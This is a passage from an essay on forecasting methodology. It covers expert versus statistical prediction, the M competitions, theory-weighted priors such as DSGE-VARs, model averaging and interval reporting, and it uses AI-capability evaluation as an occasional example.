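This is strong evidence against letting experts combine the facts of each case in their heads. It is weaker evidence against letting them choose the model, because experts designed many of the winning formulas. The psychologist Phyllis Wittman scored 343 schizophrenic patients on 30 items before electroshock therapy, using weights she had set by judgement from earlier research. Her scale predicted the correct one of five outcome categories for about 81% of the patients, while the psychiatric staff were right about 45%. The scale did better because she applied it the same way every time.

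Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) extended the comparison to world affairs. From the 1980s onwards he collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. A typical question was whether some quantity would stay about the same, rise or fall. Overall, the experts did little better than someone who gave each of the three answers an equal chance. Tetlock found no area in which they clearly outperformed crude rules that extended the recent trend, and formal time-series models did better still. These results are disappointing for defenders of expert theory, even though many of the forecasts concerned the same countries and events, which left far fewer than 80,000 independent outcomes.

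### The M competitions

Breiman's rule had its largest trials in the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982. The organisers release the early part of many time series, keep the rest hidden, and score the entrants' forecasts against it. This answers much of Efron's worry, because the inventors of the methods don't choose the tests.

The M4 forecasting competition, held in 2018, used 100,000 time series, most of them from business, economics and demography. The benchmark was an average of three versions of exponential smoothing, an old method that forecasts from past values and gives the most weight to recent ones. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark, and only one did better than repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment. But the winner, Slawek Smyl of Uber, combined exponential smoothing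 for each series with a neural network trained across many series, and his error was nearly 10% lower than the benchmark's. The runner-up used machine learning to weight the forecasts of several standard methods.

Smyl's smoothing equations fix a form in advance, with a level and a seasonal pattern, but contain no explanation of why sales or populations change. Fixing the form probably helped because many of the series were too short for a network to learn such a form by itself.

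Machine learning did much better in M5, in 2020. Teams had to forecast 28 days of sales at ten Walmart stores, for individual products and for various totals, 42,840 series in all. The leading teams mostly used boosted decision trees, which add many small trees together, each correcting the errors of those before it. The winner's error was about 22% lower than that of the best benchmark, again a form of exponential smoothing. Unlike the M4 series, the Walmart series were closely related, and entrants also had prices and a calendar of events, so a method that learned from all the products at once had much more information to use. Even so, only about 7.5% of the 5,507 teams beat the best benchmark.

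A forecaster who had taken M4 as proof that pure machine learning doesn't work would have chosen badly two years later. The record ranks methods for a particular kind of series, so someone has to judge whether the next problem involves that kind of series.

M6, which ran in 2022 and 2023, was harder. Each month for a year, teams forecast how the returns of 100 stocks and funds would rank over the next four weeks. For each asset, they gave a probability for each fifth of the ranking. Fewer than a quarter of the 163 teams beat a benchmark that gave every fifth a 20% chance.

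### When a record picks a lucky model

Choosing a model by its forecasting record has worked best where there were many comparable outcomes and forecasters learned the answers soon. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, adds that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Parole and grocery sales meet these conditions, but many other problems don't. When only a few outcomes have been observed, the model with the best record may just have been lucky.

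Suppose 100 models each forecast 20 yes-or-no events. One model has a 65% chance of being right on each event, and the other 99 have a 50% chance. If their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 99 gets 15 or more right. The better model scores higher than all the others only about 10% of the time. With 500 events, it would almost always do so.

A hundred candidate models is a small number compared with how many are possible. Breiman points out that choosing 5 predictors from 30 gives about 140,000 possible regressions, and that many of these usually fit within 1% of the best. When he removed a random 2 or 3% of the data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. Which of these models is chosen hardly matters for new cases like the old ones, but it may matter a great deal under other conditions.

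### Held-out tests and registered forecasts

The standard reply is to test the winner again on outcomes that weren't used to choose it. This exposes luck, because a coin-tosser that got 15 of 20 right has a 2% chance of doing so again. But the good model has only about a 25% chance of getting 15 of 20, so a retest at that standard would usually reject it too, and may not show which model to use instead.

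Held-out data also stop providing an independent test once the analyst uses them to choose a model. This happens if she tries a second model because the first did badly on them, and then a third. With historical data, the analyst also already knows roughly what happened. Anyone who now builds a model of the economy and tests it on 2008 knows that there was a banking crisis, and will probably include a variable for bank lending.

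Forecasters can avoid this by registering their forecasts before the outcome, as the M6 teams did, but they then have to wait for results. Four-week forecasts can produce 13 separate rounds of results in a year, whereas five-year forecasts produce two in a decade. By the time there are enough long-range results to compare the models, the process being forecast may have changed.

Bruce Hoadley, a statistician who also replied to Breiman, argued that a model which does well on test data may still do badly later because conditions change. Breiman proposed collecting data under the new conditions and refitting the model. That works for a lender or a supermarket, which sees new results every week and loses little by being wrong for a short time. It doesn't help someone who must decide before the new conditions arrive.

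AI evaluators face both kinds of problem. They can register forecasts of the next few systems' scores, check them within months and drop the statistical models that predict badly. But this doesn't test the remaining models on month-long tasks.

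## Third position: theory should enter as a weight that the data can revise

Koopmans wanted theory to fix a model's form before anyone measured anything, while Breiman wanted held-out data to choose it. A forecaster with both a theory and some data can also average the two, relying mostly on the theory when data are scarce and shifting towards the data as they accumulate. If she knows roughly how wrong the theory is, she can calculate how much weight to give it.

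### How many observations a theory is worth

Suppose a courier firm opens a new route. It has a formula that predicts the average delivery time, and the prediction is wrong by $b$ minutes. Single deliveries scatter around the true average with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ minutes, so the average of $n$ deliveries has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If the firm gives the formula a weight of $w$ and its own records a weight of $1-w$, the expected squared error is

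$$w^2b^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The formula contributes only bias and the records contribute only variance. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the weight that minimises the error:

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{b^2+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{n_0}{n_0+n}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

The firm would get the same answer by adding $n_0$ imaginary deliveries to its records, each taking exactly the predicted time. The theory therefore counts as $\sigma^2/b^2$ observations, however many real ones there are. A formula off by 2 minutes counts as 25 deliveries, and one off by 10 minutes counts as one.

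| Error of the formula, $b$ | Deliveries, $n$ | Best weight on the formula | Squared error: formula alone | Records alone | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 4 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.20 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

The firm needs to know only the size of $b$. If it also knew the direction, it could correct the formula and ignore the records.

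Trusting a theory too much does more harm than trusting it too little. Suppose the firm has four deliveries and believes that $b$ is 2 when it is really 10. It gives the formula a weight of 0.86, and its expected squared error is 75, compared with 25 for the records alone. If it believes that $b$ is 10 when it is really 2, it gives the formula a weight of 0.20, and its expected squared error is 16, which is still better than the records alone. In general, any positive weight below twice the best one beats the data alone, and any weight above that does worse. A forecaster who is unsure about $b$ should therefore assume a value near the top of the plausible range.

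### Adding artificial data from an economic theory

Economists have used this idea to estimate vector autoregressions (VARs), which have too many coefficients for the available data. In the 1980s Sims and two colleagues proposed pulling the coefficients towards a pattern in which each variable moves at random from its last value. This *Minnesota prior* improved forecasts but had no economic justification. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2003), in *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs*, instead pulled the coefficients towards the values implied by an economic theory.

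Their theory was a small *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model, a type that derives the behaviour of the whole economy from the choices of households and firms that plan ahead. In their version, households decide how much to consume and work, firms lose output when they change prices at an unusual rate, and a central bank adjusts the interest rate in response to inflation and output. Shocks to technology, government spending and monetary policy make the economy fluctuate. The theory has 13 parameters. The VAR, which uses the past four quarters of output growth, inflation and the interest rate, has 39 coefficients, and the economists fitted it to 80 quarters of data at a time.

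The combined method, DSGE-VAR, works as follows:

1. Choose values for the theory's parameters and calculate the averages, variances and correlations that data from such an economy would have.
2. Treat these as the summary of $\lambda \times 80$ artificial quarters, and add them to the 80 real ones.
3. Fit the VAR to the combined data.
4. Repeat this for many parameter values, giving more influence to those that are plausible in advance and agree with the real data.

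The theory weight $\lambda$ is the ratio of artificial to real observations. At $\lambda = 0$, the theory has no influence and the model is an ordinary VAR. As $\lambda$ approaches infinity, the VAR must satisfy the theory's restrictions exactly, although the real data still influence the theory's 13 parameters. In between, artificial observations make up $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the combined sample. Suppose the estimated effect of last quarter's inflation on this quarter's is 0.8 from the theory and 0.5 from the data. If both imply the same variance for inflation and no other variable matters, the combined estimate at $\lambda = 0.6$ is 0.61.

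Artificial data also let experts express beliefs that are hard to state as probabilities for coefficients. *Making Macro Models Behave Reasonably* (Sims, 2006) calls such data "mental observations". An economist may have no opinion about the third coefficient in the wage equation but a firm opinion about how the economy should respond to a rise in interest rates. She can add an imaginary observation that penalises coefficients implying a different response. Sims notes that forecasters already adjust model results that look unreasonable, though usually not systematically. Mental observations let anyone see how strong the adjustment is.

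### How the data choose λ

Del Negro and Schorfheide chose the $\lambda$ with the highest *marginal likelihood*, which is the probability that a model gives to the whole record, averaged over the parameter values that its prior allows. Its logarithm is the sum of the log scores a forecaster would get by forecasting the first quarter, updating the model, forecasting the second, and so on. A very small $\lambda$ makes the early forecasts so vague that they score badly, while a very large one makes them narrower, which hurts the score if the theory is wrong.

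A model with a single coefficient shows what this procedure is estimating. Let $d$ be the gap between the theory's value for the coefficient and the value estimated from the data, and let $v$ be the variance of that estimate. Del Negro, Schorfheide and colleagues (2006), in *On the Fit of New-Keynesian Models*, derive the $\lambda$ with the highest marginal likelihood for this case. If the theory gets the variance of the series right, their formula simplifies to

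$$\hat\lambda = \frac{v}{d^2 - v}$$

The courier calculation gives an ideal value of $\lambda = v/b^2$. The procedure estimates $b^2$ as $d^2 - v$. This estimate is correct on average, because $d^2$ reflects both the theory's error and the noise in the data, so its average is $b^2 + v$. When $d^2$ is smaller than $v$, noise alone could explain the gap, and the procedure sets $\lambda$ to infinity.

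### How well the mixture forecast

In their 2003 study, Del Negro and Schorfheide made forecasts from 90 starting dates between 1975 and 1997, each time using the preceding 80 quarters of data to select $\lambda$. The selected $\lambda$ was usually around 0.6, which amounts to 48 artificial quarters, though values between 0.5 and 2 fitted about equally well. One quarter ahead, the mixture's typical error was 17% smaller than the ordinary VAR's for output growth, 8% smaller for inflation and 7% smaller for the interest rate. The mixture also clearly beat a VAR that had to obey the theory.

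The economic theory explains only part of the improvement. One quarter ahead, the mixture's error for output growth was only 1% smaller than that of a VAR with the Minnesota prior, and its error for the interest rate was 8% larger. Most of the short-range improvement came from restraining the coefficients, which the Minnesota prior did about as well without any economics. The theory probably did help four years ahead, where the mixture's error was 22% smaller than the Minnesota version's for output growth and 10% smaller for inflation.

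The 2006 study used a much larger theory, adapted from a model by Frank Smets and Raf Wouters, who also co-wrote the study. It covered seven variables and used 120 quarters of data at a time. The selected $\lambda$ was between 0.75 and 1.25, or 90 to 150 artificial quarters. The table shows how much each method reduced the typical forecast error relative to an ordinary VAR, over 58 starting dates between 1985 and 2000. Negative numbers mean larger errors.

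| Variable | Mixture, 1 quarter ahead | Theory alone, 1 quarter | Mixture, 8 quarters ahead | Theory alone, 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 16% | 1% | 14% | −103% |
| Consumption | −7% | −16% | 22% | 12% |
| Investment | 18% | −4% | −17% | −158% |
| Hours worked | 10% | −14% | 1% | −127% |
| Real wage | 8% | 7% | 18% | 37% |
| Inflation | 11% | 8% | 37% | 30% |
| Interest rate | 27% | 28% | 9% | 17% |
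| Joint measure of all seven | 11% | 4% | 9% | 0% |

On the joint measure, the mixture did better than either the theory or the data alone. But for forecasts two years ahead, the theory alone was best for the real wage and the interest rate, and the data alone were best for investment. Del Negro and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the theory's assumption that output, consumption, investment and the real wage all grow at the same rate in the long run, which doesn't hold in the data.

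The study also shows why it is risky to compare only the two extremes. For the thirty years starting in 1974, the marginal likelihood was about 150 times higher for the theory than for a VAR with a very weak prior. For the thirty years starting in 1970, it was more than a million times higher for the VAR, even though the two periods share 26 years of data. In both periods, the best mixture beat the better extreme by about 70 points on the logarithmic scale, an enormous margin. Shifting the sample by four years would have reversed a choice between pure theory and pure data but left the choice of $\lambda$ much the same.

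### The later record, including 2008

Later studies are less favourable to mixing. Kolasa, Rubaszek and Skrzypczyński (2010) found that a newer version of the Smets-Wouters model forecast better alone than in a mixture. In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) suggest that one reason is that the model's builders had added features specifically to improve its forecasts. The result fits the courier formula, which gives more weight to a theory with a smaller error. But those added features also mean that the theory already drew on much of the data, so its fit to the same data is weaker evidence of how well it will predict new data.

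Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested the newer Smets-Wouters model on the years from 1992 to 2007. They used only the data that forecasters had at each date, but the model's builders had designed it to fit the record up to about 2004. In several cases the model's forecasts got worse relative to its rivals' towards the end of the period, on data its builders hadn't seen, which is some evidence of overfitting. The decline was clearest for inflation. For output growth the model's relative accuracy improved, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. No method was best throughout. A simple regression on a variable's own past usually forecast output growth best one quarter ahead and the theory-based model did best two years ahead, while the reverse held for inflation.

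The 2008 recession was a harder test. Del Negro and Schorfheide reconstructed what several DSGE models, used without mixing, would have forecast. In July 2008, a version of the Smets-Wouters model predicted weak but positive growth that year and a recovery in 2009, much like the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. In January 2009, after Lehman Brothers had failed but before official fourth-quarter output figures were available, the model estimated that American output had grown by 0.5% in that quarter, whereas it had actually fallen by about 1.7%.

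A second version of the model included a theory of how trouble in credit markets reduces investment. It also used the gap between the interest rates on corporate and government bonds, which widens when lenders are worried. Given the fourth quarter's figures for this gap and the central bank's interest rate, it estimated that quarter's growth at about −1.3%, the same as the Blue Chip forecasters. Del Negro and Schorfheide regard this as a considerable achievement, since the forecasters had much more information. However, the economists ran the comparison after the crisis, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast registered beforehand would have been.

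From 1992 to 2011, the version without credit markets was more accurate on average. A weight learned from the quiet years would therefore have been higher for the version that failed in the crisis. In Haavelmo's terms, credit problems had little factual influence in those years, although their potential influence was large.

### Keeping the theory's variables and selecting the rest

In *Model Discovery and Trygve Haavelmo's Legacy* (2015), the econometricians David Hendry and Søren Johansen proposed a different way to combine theory and data. The analyst always keeps the variables specified by theory, adds a long list of other candidates, and uses the data to select only among those candidates.

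Trying many extra variables would ordinarily change the estimates for the theory's own variables. Hendry and Johansen avoid this by first removing from each candidate whatever the theory's variables can predict about it. The remainder is uncorrelated with those variables in the sample, so the least-squares estimates of their effects are the same whichever candidates the analyst keeps. If the theory is complete, the search does little harm, because only about one in 100 irrelevant candidates will pass a 1% significance test by chance. If the theory has left out something important, the search may find it. The analyst can then put the original variable back to separate its effect from those of the theory's variables.

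This arrangement is attractive when experts know some of the causes but doubt that they know them all. They have to specify less than they would for a DSGE model, because they supply the variables but not the sizes of the effects. But the method needs enough data to find what is missing. Suppose an omitted variable's effect is four times its standard error in a sample of 100. A 1% test will find it about 92% of the time. In a sample of 25, the effect is only twice its standard error, and the test will find it roughly a quarter of the time. The method also can't find a missing cause unless that cause is on the list and varied during the period the data cover.

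### Learning how wrong the theory is

The courier formula gives the best weight only if the forecaster knows $b$, and she wants help from a theory because she has little data. She can use the marginal likelihood to estimate $b$ from the gap between theory and data, but a single gap gives a very poor estimate.

The firm with four deliveries could learn the weight from its own records, using $\hat\lambda = v/(d^2-v)$. If the formula is off by 10 minutes, noise will hide the error 16% of the time and the firm will trust the formula completely. Overall, its expected squared error is about 36, compared with 25 if it ignored the formula. If the formula is off by 2 minutes, the learned weight gives an error of about 11, which is better than 25 but much worse than the 3.4 the firm could achieve if it knew $b$.

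More data doesn't entirely remove the problem. With 100 deliveries and a formula that is off by 2 minutes, the learned weight gives an error of about 1.45, compared with 1 for the records alone. In both bad cases, the theory's error is twice the standard error of the data, so it is large enough to worsen the estimate but hard to tell apart from noise.

A theory that makes many predictions is easier to assess. Pirmin Fessler and Maximilian Kasy use this in *How to Use Economic Theory to Improve Estimators* (2019), with labour demand as one application. They assume that the true coefficients differ from the theory's values by random amounts, estimate the typical size of these differences from all the coefficients together, and shrink each estimate towards the theory, more strongly when the differences are small. Suppose there are 20 coefficients, each estimated with a variance of 4, and the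 average squared gap between estimate and theory is 10. Sampling noise accounts for 4 of this, so the theory's own mean squared error is about 6, and the theory gets a weight of $4/(4+6) = 0.4$. If the data give an estimate of 5 for a coefficient and the theory predicts 2, the combined estimate is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.8$.

If the 20 gaps are independent, their average square has a standard error of about 3, compared with about 14 for the square of a single gap. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that with three or more independent and equally precise estimates, a suitable rule of this type has a lower expected total squared error than the data alone, however wrong the theory is. Fessler and Kasy's approach is therefore the best answer to the objection that $b$ is unknown.

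The result applies to the total error, so individual estimates can still get worse. The forecasts in the 2006 study show this, since the same $\lambda$ had to be used for both the real wage, which the theory predicted well two years ahead, and investment, which it predicted terribly. The approach also requires many separate predictions that can be checked. If a theory predicts only that some curve will rise, or that progress will continue, the forecaster has almost nothing from which to estimate the theory's error.

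### Weights outside the range of the data

Even a well-estimated $\lambda$ describes only how wrong the theory was under the conditions in the record. Suppose a theory predicts the straight line from the braking example, which is a metre off at the test speeds and 41 metres off at 40 metres per second. With a measurement variance of 4, the theory is worth $4/1 = 4$ measurements at each test speed and deserves a lot of weight there. At 40 metres per second it is worth about 0.002 of a measurement.

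The weight chosen from the data can also be too small. Estimates from data usually become less precise as forecasts look further ahead, so a theory whose error stays the same deserves more weight in long-range forecasts. Del Negro and Schorfheide found that the $\lambda$ that would have worked best tended to be larger for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. The marginal likelihood adds up the scores of one-quarter-ahead forecasts, so it can't directly choose a different weight for a forecast four years ahead.

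Sims's extension of the method lets the forecaster give the theory more weight for slow movements in the economy than for fast ones. He points out that central bank economists already trust their theories more about the long run. That trust is only partly justified, since the theory in the 2006 study was particularly wrong about long-run growth rates. The forecaster also has far fewer long-run outcomes from which to learn the long-run weight.

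To predict the effects of a change of policy, Del Negro and Schorfheide also had to assume that the correction the data had made to the theory under the old policy would still be right under the new one. They had no evidence for this, and Lucas's argument is a reason to doubt it. Their example was the Federal Reserve, which began to raise interest rates more aggressively when inflation rose after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. They fitted their mixture to data from before the change, replaced the old policy rule in the theory with a stronger one, and predicted how much the economy would fluctuate afterwards. The predictions for inflation were close to what happened, but the mixture did not predict the fall in the variability of output growth. Even the inflation result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the strength of the new policy rule came from later studies of the Volcker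 years.

Weighting therefore works best for forecasts that resemble those in the record. For forecasts further beyond the record, the forecaster has to judge how fast the theory's error grows compared with the data's, and that judgement can affect the forecast more than her measurements do. The same problem affects long-range forecasts of AI capabilities, where the prior can determine the answer.

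## Fourth position: report every model that survives

If a forecaster can't tell how fast a theory's error grows, she has no good basis for choosing how much weight to give it. She can instead report the results of every model that the data haven't ruled out, and state each model's assumptions. Readers can then find the result that matches their own beliefs and see which disagreements matter.

The case for reporting every surviving model is that a single model's margin of error leaves out the chance that it is the wrong model. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, divides the uncertainty in an estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and misspecification error, which doesn't. If their standard deviations are 6 and 8, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{36+64} = 10$. Collecting a hundred times as much data of the same kind cuts the sampling error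 to 0.6, but the total falls only to about 8. Leamer adds that the data contain no information about the size of the misspecification error, so the analyst has to judge it.

When several models fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Manski (2026) writes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that he knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. AIC penalizes complexity to guard against overfitting, but this doesn't answer his objection, which concerns models that even unlimited data couldn't distinguish.

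### Does the death penalty deter murder?

As an example, Leamer regressed the 1950 murder rates of 44 American states on three groups of variables: punishment (such as the chance of execution after a conviction), economic conditions (such as income and unemployment) and social conditions (such as the share of young people). With all the variables included, each execution appeared to prevent about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7.2.

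He then imagined five analysts with different views about what causes murder. Each always includes the variables she considers important, and may drop the others or combine them in any fixed proportions. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates each could obtain. Negative numbers mean executions prevent murders.

| Leamer's name for the analyst | Variables she always includes | Change in murders per execution |
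|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Chance of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 to 4.10 |

The first two analysts can report that executions deter murder whichever of their models they use. The other three can't tell whether executions reduce or increase murders. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data is too fragile to believe, and that researchers should report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions instead of reporting a favourite estimate.

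His ranges leave out sampling error, so the rational maximizer's result looks firmer than it is. In the full regression, the standard error alone gives a 95% interval of about −27 to +1. McAleer and Veall (1989), in *How Fragile Are Fragile Inferences?*, estimated standard errors for the ends of the ranges and found some of them large enough to warrant caution.

The ranges also include estimates from models that fit badly. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* shows that the ranges depend on the F-statistic, which measures how much worse the model fits when the analyst drops the doubtful variables. Other things being equal, stronger evidence that some of those variables belong makes a range wider. This is a good objection to Leamer's method, but an analyst can meet it by reporting only models that fit about as well as the best one.

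### From a point to an interval

Manski starts with the weakest assumptions and adds stronger ones step by step. His "law of decreasing credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

Suppose an evaluator gives an AI system 1,000 tasks, and 200 runs crash for technical reasons before producing a result. The system completes 480 of the other 800, or 60%. If $q$ is the share of the crashed runs that would have succeeded, the true success rate is

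$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2q$$

The evaluator can assume that crashes have nothing to do with the tasks, so that $q = 0.6$ and the success rate is exactly 60%. But long tasks may be both harder and more likely to crash. If she assumes only that the crashed runs would have succeeded no more often than the rest, the rate is between 48% and 60%. If she assumes nothing about them, it is between 48% and 68%. Testing 100,000 tasks wouldn't narrow this interval if a fifth of the runs still crashed, because its width equals the share of missing results.

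A credible extra assumption can narrow an interval a lot. Manski imagines data on three doctors' patients that put the survival rate between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first doctor, 0.2 and 0.6 for the second, and 0.5 and 1 for the third. If all three groups have the same underlying survival rate, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The first doctor's interval is the shortest, but it doesn't narrow the result because the other two set both bounds. If the three intervals had not overlapped, the data would have refuted the assumption.

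### Running every defensible analysis

In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst lists every defensible choice at each step, runs all the combinations and reports all the results. A *specification curve* shows the results in order of size and marks which choices produced each one. Both methods depend on one analyst's list of choices, so some researchers instead give the same data to many analysts and compare their analyses.

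Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams of analysts the records of 2,053 footballers and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

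The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs, and ratings of each other's work didn't readily explain the differences.

The full range of estimates exaggerates the disagreement, because the team with the highest estimate reported an interval of 0.11 to 78.66, and 15 of the 29 estimates were between 1.21 and 1.39. Some teams disagreed with great confidence, which is more worrying. One reported a 95% interval of 1.01 to 1.05 and another reported 1.70 to 1.72, so neither interval came close to covering the uncertainty about which model to use.

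Part of the spread came from ambiguity in the question, which could be about whether dark-skinned players receive more red cards overall or whether referees punish them more for the same conduct. Only under the second reading should analysts adjust for things like a player's position. A multiverse analysis of the same data used the second reading throughout. Age, height and weight could each be left out, or entered as a straight line or a curve. There were also three options for position, three for club or country, and two for the share of matches won, which makes $3^5 \times 2 = 486$ models. Their odds ratios had a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 across the 29 teams. Analysts should therefore agree on exactly what they are estimating before varying the model.

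### Averaging the survivors

A user who needs one forecast can take a weighted average of the models' predicted probabilities. In *Bayesian model averaging*, each model's weight is the probability that it is the true model, given the data. This probability is proportional to the model's prior probability times its marginal likelihood. *Stacking* chooses the weights that give the combined forecast the best log score on held-out data.

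Stacking and Bayesian averaging can give very different forecasts when none of the candidate models is true. Suppose model A gives an AI system an 80% chance of completing each task of a certain kind, model B gives it 30%, and the truth is 60%. Neither model has any parameters to fit, so every result counts as held-out data. If 6 of the first 10 attempts succeed, stacking gives A a weight of 0.6 and forecasts 60%. Bayesian averaging with equal priors gives A a weight of 0.71 and forecasts 65%. After 60 successes in 100 attempts, stacking still forecasts 60%. But the data are now about 6,200 times as probable under A as under B, so Bayesian averaging gives A nearly all the weight and forecasts 80%.

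More data made the Bayesian forecast worse because the method assumes that one of the candidates is true, so it shifted weight toward A, the less wrong of the two. If A were true, both methods would end up giving it all the weight. Stacking is therefore the better choice when nobody thinks any of the models is true and there are enough outcomes. With only ten attempts, it would put all its weight on one model by chance about 22% of the time.

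Averages can also look more accurate than they are. Climate scientists often average the projections of many models, partly because the average has matched the past climate better than the individual models did on average. Manski points out that this can follow from algebra alone. If two models predict 2 and 4 degrees of warming and the truth is 2, their squared errors are 0 and 4, which average 2. The averaged forecast of 3 has a squared error of only 1, although the first model was exactly right. Manski would keep the projections separate and choose a policy that allows for any credible model being correct. Separate results also preserve important disagreements, such as whether the growth curves fitted to METR's data level off.

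### When the argument itself may be wrong

All the models on the list may share a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered the consequences for very small risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main example. Let $X$ be a disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument for its probability is sound. Then

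$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

A safety report usually gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, making the total about 100 times the reported figure. Refining the calculation to lower that figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

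Larger risks are much less sensitive to the chance of a flaw in the argument. If the argument puts the risk at 10%, a one in 1,000 chance changes the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The formula's weak point is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, which somebody has to estimate without the argument. This probability may be very low, since a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but a claim that the risk is one in a billion depends on it.

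### Can anyone act on a range?

In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers. Cochran later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful, and many researchers feel the same about ranges in general.

A wide range doesn't prevent a decision if every value in it supports the same choice. When the values support different choices, Manski recommends *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have been, and minimax regret means picking the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

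Suppose treatment A has a survival rate between 50% and 60%, and treatment B between 40% and 90%. With A, survival could be up to 40 percentage points lower than with B, if A's rate is 50% and B's is 90%. With B, survival could be at most 20 points lower than with A, so under the rule B is the better choice. If a health service can divide its patients between the treatments, it should give B to two thirds of them, which limits the largest regret to about 13 points.

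This rule shows that people can act on a range, but its decision depends on the most extreme models in the range. If somebody adds a model in which B's survival rate is only 10%, choosing B could lose 50 points, and the rule switches to A.

### Choosing the candidates

Someone therefore has to decide which models are credible enough to include, partly on theoretical grounds. Leamer called this the horizon problem. A researcher studying how fertiliser affects crops may adjust for light, rainfall, temperature and soil depth, but there is no formal way to tell whether something important is still missing from the list. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* objects that Leamer's method is arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace.

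Reporting more models doesn't always make a report better. In the red-card data, models that adjusted for a player's club gave odds ratios about 0.12 lower on average than models that didn't. Clubs may teach more or less aggressive play, which is a reason to adjust for club. But top clubs may also avoid players who often get red cards, and then adjusting for club would distort the estimate. Deciding whether to adjust for club requires a theory of how footballers' careers work, which can't be obtained by counting models.

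The objection shows that this position needs theory. It is a weaker objection to reporting several models, because a critic can add a candidate to a published list and see what changes. An analyst who reports only one model has also chosen which models to consider, but readers can't see which ones she left out.

### When the models agree

Candidate models can all give much the same answer and still be wrong. All 486 red-card models had odds ratios above 1, which looks like strong evidence of bias, but the records don't show how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. If darker-skinned players typically played longer, they had more time to earn a red card, and all 486 models would be wrong in the same direction. A missing factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make a typical estimate statistically insignificant.

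The formula for correlated results applies to models too. If the errors of 20 equally good models have a correlation of 0.8, their average is worth only about 1.2 independent models. Climate studies face this problem because they usually include whichever models research groups choose to contribute, and those models share much of their physics.

Leamer compares such agreement to asking room after room of volunteers to measure the width of a coin with a ruler. At some point it is better to buy a micrometer. He calculates that averaging two equally uncertain studies with independent biases halves the variance due to misspecification, which no amount of similar data can do. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke think Leamer was right about the problem but not necessarily about the remedy. They favour research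 designs that come closer to experiments. Manski replies that such designs often precisely answer a different question from the one a policymaker asked. A new set of tasks or a study of systems at work would test an AI evaluator's forecast better than another curve fitted to the same results.

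## Few outcomes: elections, civil wars and the first wave of an epidemic

All four positions rely on past outcomes, if only to discard models that have failed. A forecaster can learn less from a record with few outcomes, and many important events are rare. The United States elects a president every four years, few countries enter civil war in any given year, and in March 2020 nobody had any record of forecasting COVID-19.

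### How many outcomes it takes to rank two forecasters

Suppose that each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and a rival always says 60%. On the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what happened), the better forecaster gains $\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$ on the rival when the event happens and loses $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$ when it doesn't. The average gain per outcome is

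$$0.7 \times 0.154 - 0.3 \times 0.288 = 0.0216$$

and its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \times (0.154 + 0.288) = 0.2025$$

After $n$ independent outcomes, the expected lead is $0.0216n$, while luck typically moves the lead by $0.2025\sqrt{n}$. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a lead counts as significant if it exceeds 1.645 times the typical effect of luck. The expected lead reaches that point when

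$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.2025}{0.0216}\right)^2 \approx 240$$

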